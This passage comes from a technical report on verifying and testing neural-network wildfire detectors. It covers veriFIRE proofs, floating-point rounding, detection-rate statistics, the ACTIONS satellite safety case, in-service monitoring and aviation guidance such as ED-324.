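| Too weak | A detector with a known fault passes, or the real one passes and then misses fires in tests | The lowest intensity is well above that of the fires the client cares about |
| Vacuous | Every detector passes, including the inverted one | Swapped bounds leave the input set empty |
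| Wrong artefact | The result changes on replay | Old weights, swapped frames or an inaccurate surrogate |

A weak specification produces too few counterexamples, so engineers can't find the weakness by studying them. They have to break the detector on purpose and check whether any query fails. For example, they could force the score to 0 whenever a fire lies within 0.1 pixels of the right-hand edge of its pixel. If the blur tolerance property still holds, the range of positions it covers doesn't extend to that edge.

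The team could also force the score to 0 whenever the earlier frame contains a trace of the fire. None of the current queries would catch this fault, because their earlier frames never contain a fire.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding errors could invalidate guarantees that verifiers derive for exact arithmetic.

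A rounded sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Manino and colleagues point out that the ONNX file format doesn't necessarily fix the order of operations. On parallel hardware, the order can vary between two runs on the same image.

Rounding can also break monotonicity. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a replacement for the sigmoid that takes less compute and is defined as x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. This drop violates the property, although it is so small that it wouldn't matter to a fire service.

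The difference can be much larger if someone designs the network to exploit it. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on a chosen type of computer. These networks misled every verifier tested. A detector that Elbit trains itself is unlikely to contain such a trap, but a client who receives a network from an unknown supplier can't assume this.

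For an ordinary network, a margin can account for rounding error. If the deployed score never differs from the exact score by more than δ, proving that the exact score is at least τ + δ guarantees that the deployed score is at least τ. Anchored monotonicity compares two scores, and each can be wrong by δ, so even if the exact score is proven never to fall below its baseline, the deployed score could fall below its own by up to 2δ. The team can estimate δ by running both versions on recorded crops, although a sample may miss the largest difference. *No Soundness in the Real World* also mentions fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible way to make proofs apply to the deployed network.

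Another option is to verify the program code itself with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools, in their 2024 versions, on 912 tasks taken from neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the tasks, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. CBMC, which gave the most answers, was wrong in 121 of 492 cases. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, which rules them out for the veriFIRE detector for now.

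### Fires that the first network misses

The veriFIRE proofs don't apply to fires that the first network misses. If that network proposes a region for 98% of fires, the two networks together cannot detect more than 98%.

The clients' guarantee about stronger fires has the same gap. If the first network proposes a region for a weak fire but not for the same fire at twice the strength, the system misses the stronger fire, even though detection preservation may still hold for the second network. In 2022, the team planned to write properties for the other parts of the system, but the 2026 paper again covers only the second network.

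The proofs can also fail to cover a new fire if the first network proposes it late. If the proposal comes one frame late, the earlier frame of the crop already contains the fire.

The team therefore has to measure the first network's detection rate. A test on 149 fires without a miss supports a claim of more than 98%, with 95% confidence, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. For the second network, 99 proposed fires without a miss support a claim of more than 97%. Multiplying the two rates gives

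0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506,

so the pair would meet a 95% requirement. But each claim has up to a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, so this argument guarantees only 90% confidence in the combined figure.

Testing both networks together on whole frames is simpler. Fifty-nine fires without a miss would support a 95% claim for the pair, just as they would for the satellite network. Testing the pair also accounts for any tendency of the two networks to miss the same kinds of fire.

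### What the ACTIONS tests support

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins and colleagues published one for the ACTIONS satellite network, whose evidence comes from three rounds of testing rather than formal proofs.

In the first round, the developers tested the network on 1,000 labelled image tiles. They counted 8 missed fires and no false alarms, and concluded that the network had found 99.2% of visible fires. That percentage is calculated over all 1,000 tiles, although the project's data requirements call for some tiles without fires. If only 160 of the tiles contained a fire, 8 misses would be a miss rate of 5%, the most the requirement allows.

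The count of false alarms also depends on how the developers defined one. They divided the number of pixels that both the network and the label marked as "no fire" by the number that at least one of them did, and counted a false alarm only if the result was below 0.99. A tile has 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels. On a tile without a fire, the network could label 23 pixels as burning and still get

(2,304 − 23) / 2,304 ≈ 0.9900.

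This is just above the limit, so the tile would not count as a false alarm, even though 23 pixels cover about two hectares. The measure is too weak, and a property can be too weak in the same way.

For the second round, a separate organisation collected images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairies. The network failed on every urban image, with large numbers of false detections. It failed on only one other image, where its outline didn't match the fire closely enough, and the researchers hadn't yet found out why. The urban failures may come from the training labels, which sometimes marked intense heat in towns as fire. The first round could easily have missed this problem because its labels came from the same source.

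Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network isn't suitable for urban areas and that the safety case should list this as a limitation. But the system requirement is still to find 95% of fires in the whole area of interest, so either the users accept a narrower requirement or another system has to find the urban fires.

The third round simulated satellite passes over Oregon, with real images and the satellite's type of hardware. The researchers planned to compare the results with detections from FIRMS, but its satellites had passed over at too different a time. They inspected the images by eye instead, and judged the ambiguous pixels in three ways:

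| Treatment of ambiguous pixels | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network made 921 detections. On the critical reading, 96 of these were false and 825 were real, so the 7 misses are about 0.8% of real fires. This is well within the 5% allowance, but only for the simulated conditions.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Hawkins and colleagues compare these counts with the limit of 52 a month, but the counts come from a simulated pass, not a month of service. The critical reading gives 96 false alarms, nearly twice the limit, though they say it "marginally missed" the limit. On the moderate reading, two such passes would already exceed the limit, with 54 false alarms. A pass with 921 detections may be unusually busy, so most passes could produce fewer, but the team would need to simulate a typical month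 to find out. It would also have to choose between the three readings, since the count ranges from 0 to 96 depending on which one it uses.

### Monitoring the assumptions in service

Proofs and tests both assume certain conditions of use, and some of those conditions can change after deployment. The veriFIRE system could record how well the two frames of each crop line up, whether the ground and season resemble those in the recorded flights, and whether a periodic calibration still puts the sensor's blur within the allowed range. The RTX aircraft system described by Mavridou and colleagues has monitors of this kind, which set a warning flag when a learned component receives data unlike the data it was built for.

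The share of flagged crops limits what the team can claim. Suppose that tests support a 97% detection rate when the assumptions hold, but that they fail for 10% of fires. Without evidence about that 10%, the team can claim only

0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873,

or about 87% of fires overall.

The monitors need testing too. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a project whose engineers wrote 20 requirements in FRET for a robot that grasps space debris, checked them with a program verifier, and monitored the robot as it ran. The monitors could detect faults that the engineers introduced deliberately. Tests on physical hardware also revealed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

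Missed fires are harder to monitor. The ACTIONS satellites would send short alerts first, then images of the affected areas with the remaining bandwidth. Those images can show that an alert was false, but they won't reveal a fire elsewhere that the network missed. The project plans to compare its alerts with other fire detection sources, but these may observe the area at different times, as FIRMS did in the simulation. For an airborne system, the team could take fires that the fire service has confirmed on the ground and check whether the aircraft flew over them earlier without raising an alert.

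| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects 95% of fires | Tests of both networks together on representative flights | Unrepresentative flights, or a poor definition of a detected fire |
| False alarms stay within the client's limit | Recorded flights without fires, measured per hour or month | New terrain, or too little flying time |
| On a recorded background, a detected fire stays detected as it doubles in strength | Proof for the second network, and tests of the first | Rounding, or a region that the first network stops proposing |
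| The detector finds every point-like fire in the stated ranges on a recorded background | Blur tolerance proof | Surrogate error, or a crop that isn't centred on the fire |
| Conditions in service match those in the tests and proofs | Monitoring | Changes that no monitor measures |

### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation bodies have not yet published a final joint standard for learned components. In Europe, the main guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose concept paper *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, on how companies can comply in practice with "learning assurance", EASA's term for showing that the learning process hasn't left unacceptable errors in a component.

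EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the standard that manufacturers are waiting for, so it has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. Their joint committee dates from 2019 and had published two preparatory documents, a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, by August 2025 (SAE International, 2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that month.

The publication date has slipped at least twice. An earlier version of the committee's EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2025, the SAE slides gave June 2026, and EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Its title has also changed from a "process standard" for products that use AI to "development and assurance considerations" for equipment that uses machine learning.

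The committee has considered formal methods. In March 2025, EUROCAE (2025) released a video in which specialists from Boeing and Collins Aerospace discuss their use in the draft. It is unclear from the announcement whether the draft requires proofs or only accepts them as evidence. Until the final text appears, a company that wants credit for a proof should agree with its regulator in advance which claim the proof will support. An aviation regulator may be less concerned than the fire service about a detector that only reports fires, so the stricter demands could come from the client.

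### How much weight proofs should carry

One argument for proofs is that the usual methods of software assurance don't work well for neural networks. Hawkins and colleagues list three assumptions of those methods that don't hold for learned components: that developers break requirements down to the level of the code, that people can understand the resulting program, and that standard measures show when testing has covered enough of the program. A proof partly makes up for the lack of such measures, because it covers every value in a stated set.

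The 2022 *veriFIRE* paper adds that statistical testing alone is inadequate for the guarantee that clients want about stronger fires.

But testing can quickly give strong evidence about planted fires. About 3 million random tests without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than one planted fire in a million on a given background. A GPU could probably run those tests on such a small network within minutes, whereas the average blur proof took over two hours. Only tests can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate that clients ask for. The ACTIONS tests also found the failures in towns, which no proof would have revealed unless someone had already written a property about towns.

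Engineers should therefore rely mainly on testing to check a requirement such as "report 95% of fires". The 2026 *veriFIRE* paper itself says that verification needs more work before it can be part of the standard development process.

Proofs are most valuable when an average would hide a fault that always affects the same client. Suppose one sensor in 1,000 has an amount of blur that makes the detector miss fires within 0.1 pixels of a corner in both directions. Those positions make up 4% of the pixel's area, so random tests across all sensors would miss only one fire in 25,000. The client who bought that sensor would miss one in 25 on every flight. A tester could find the problem by grouping the results by blur and position, but only if they thought to do so. A proof of blur tolerance rules it out, on that background, for every sensor in the range.
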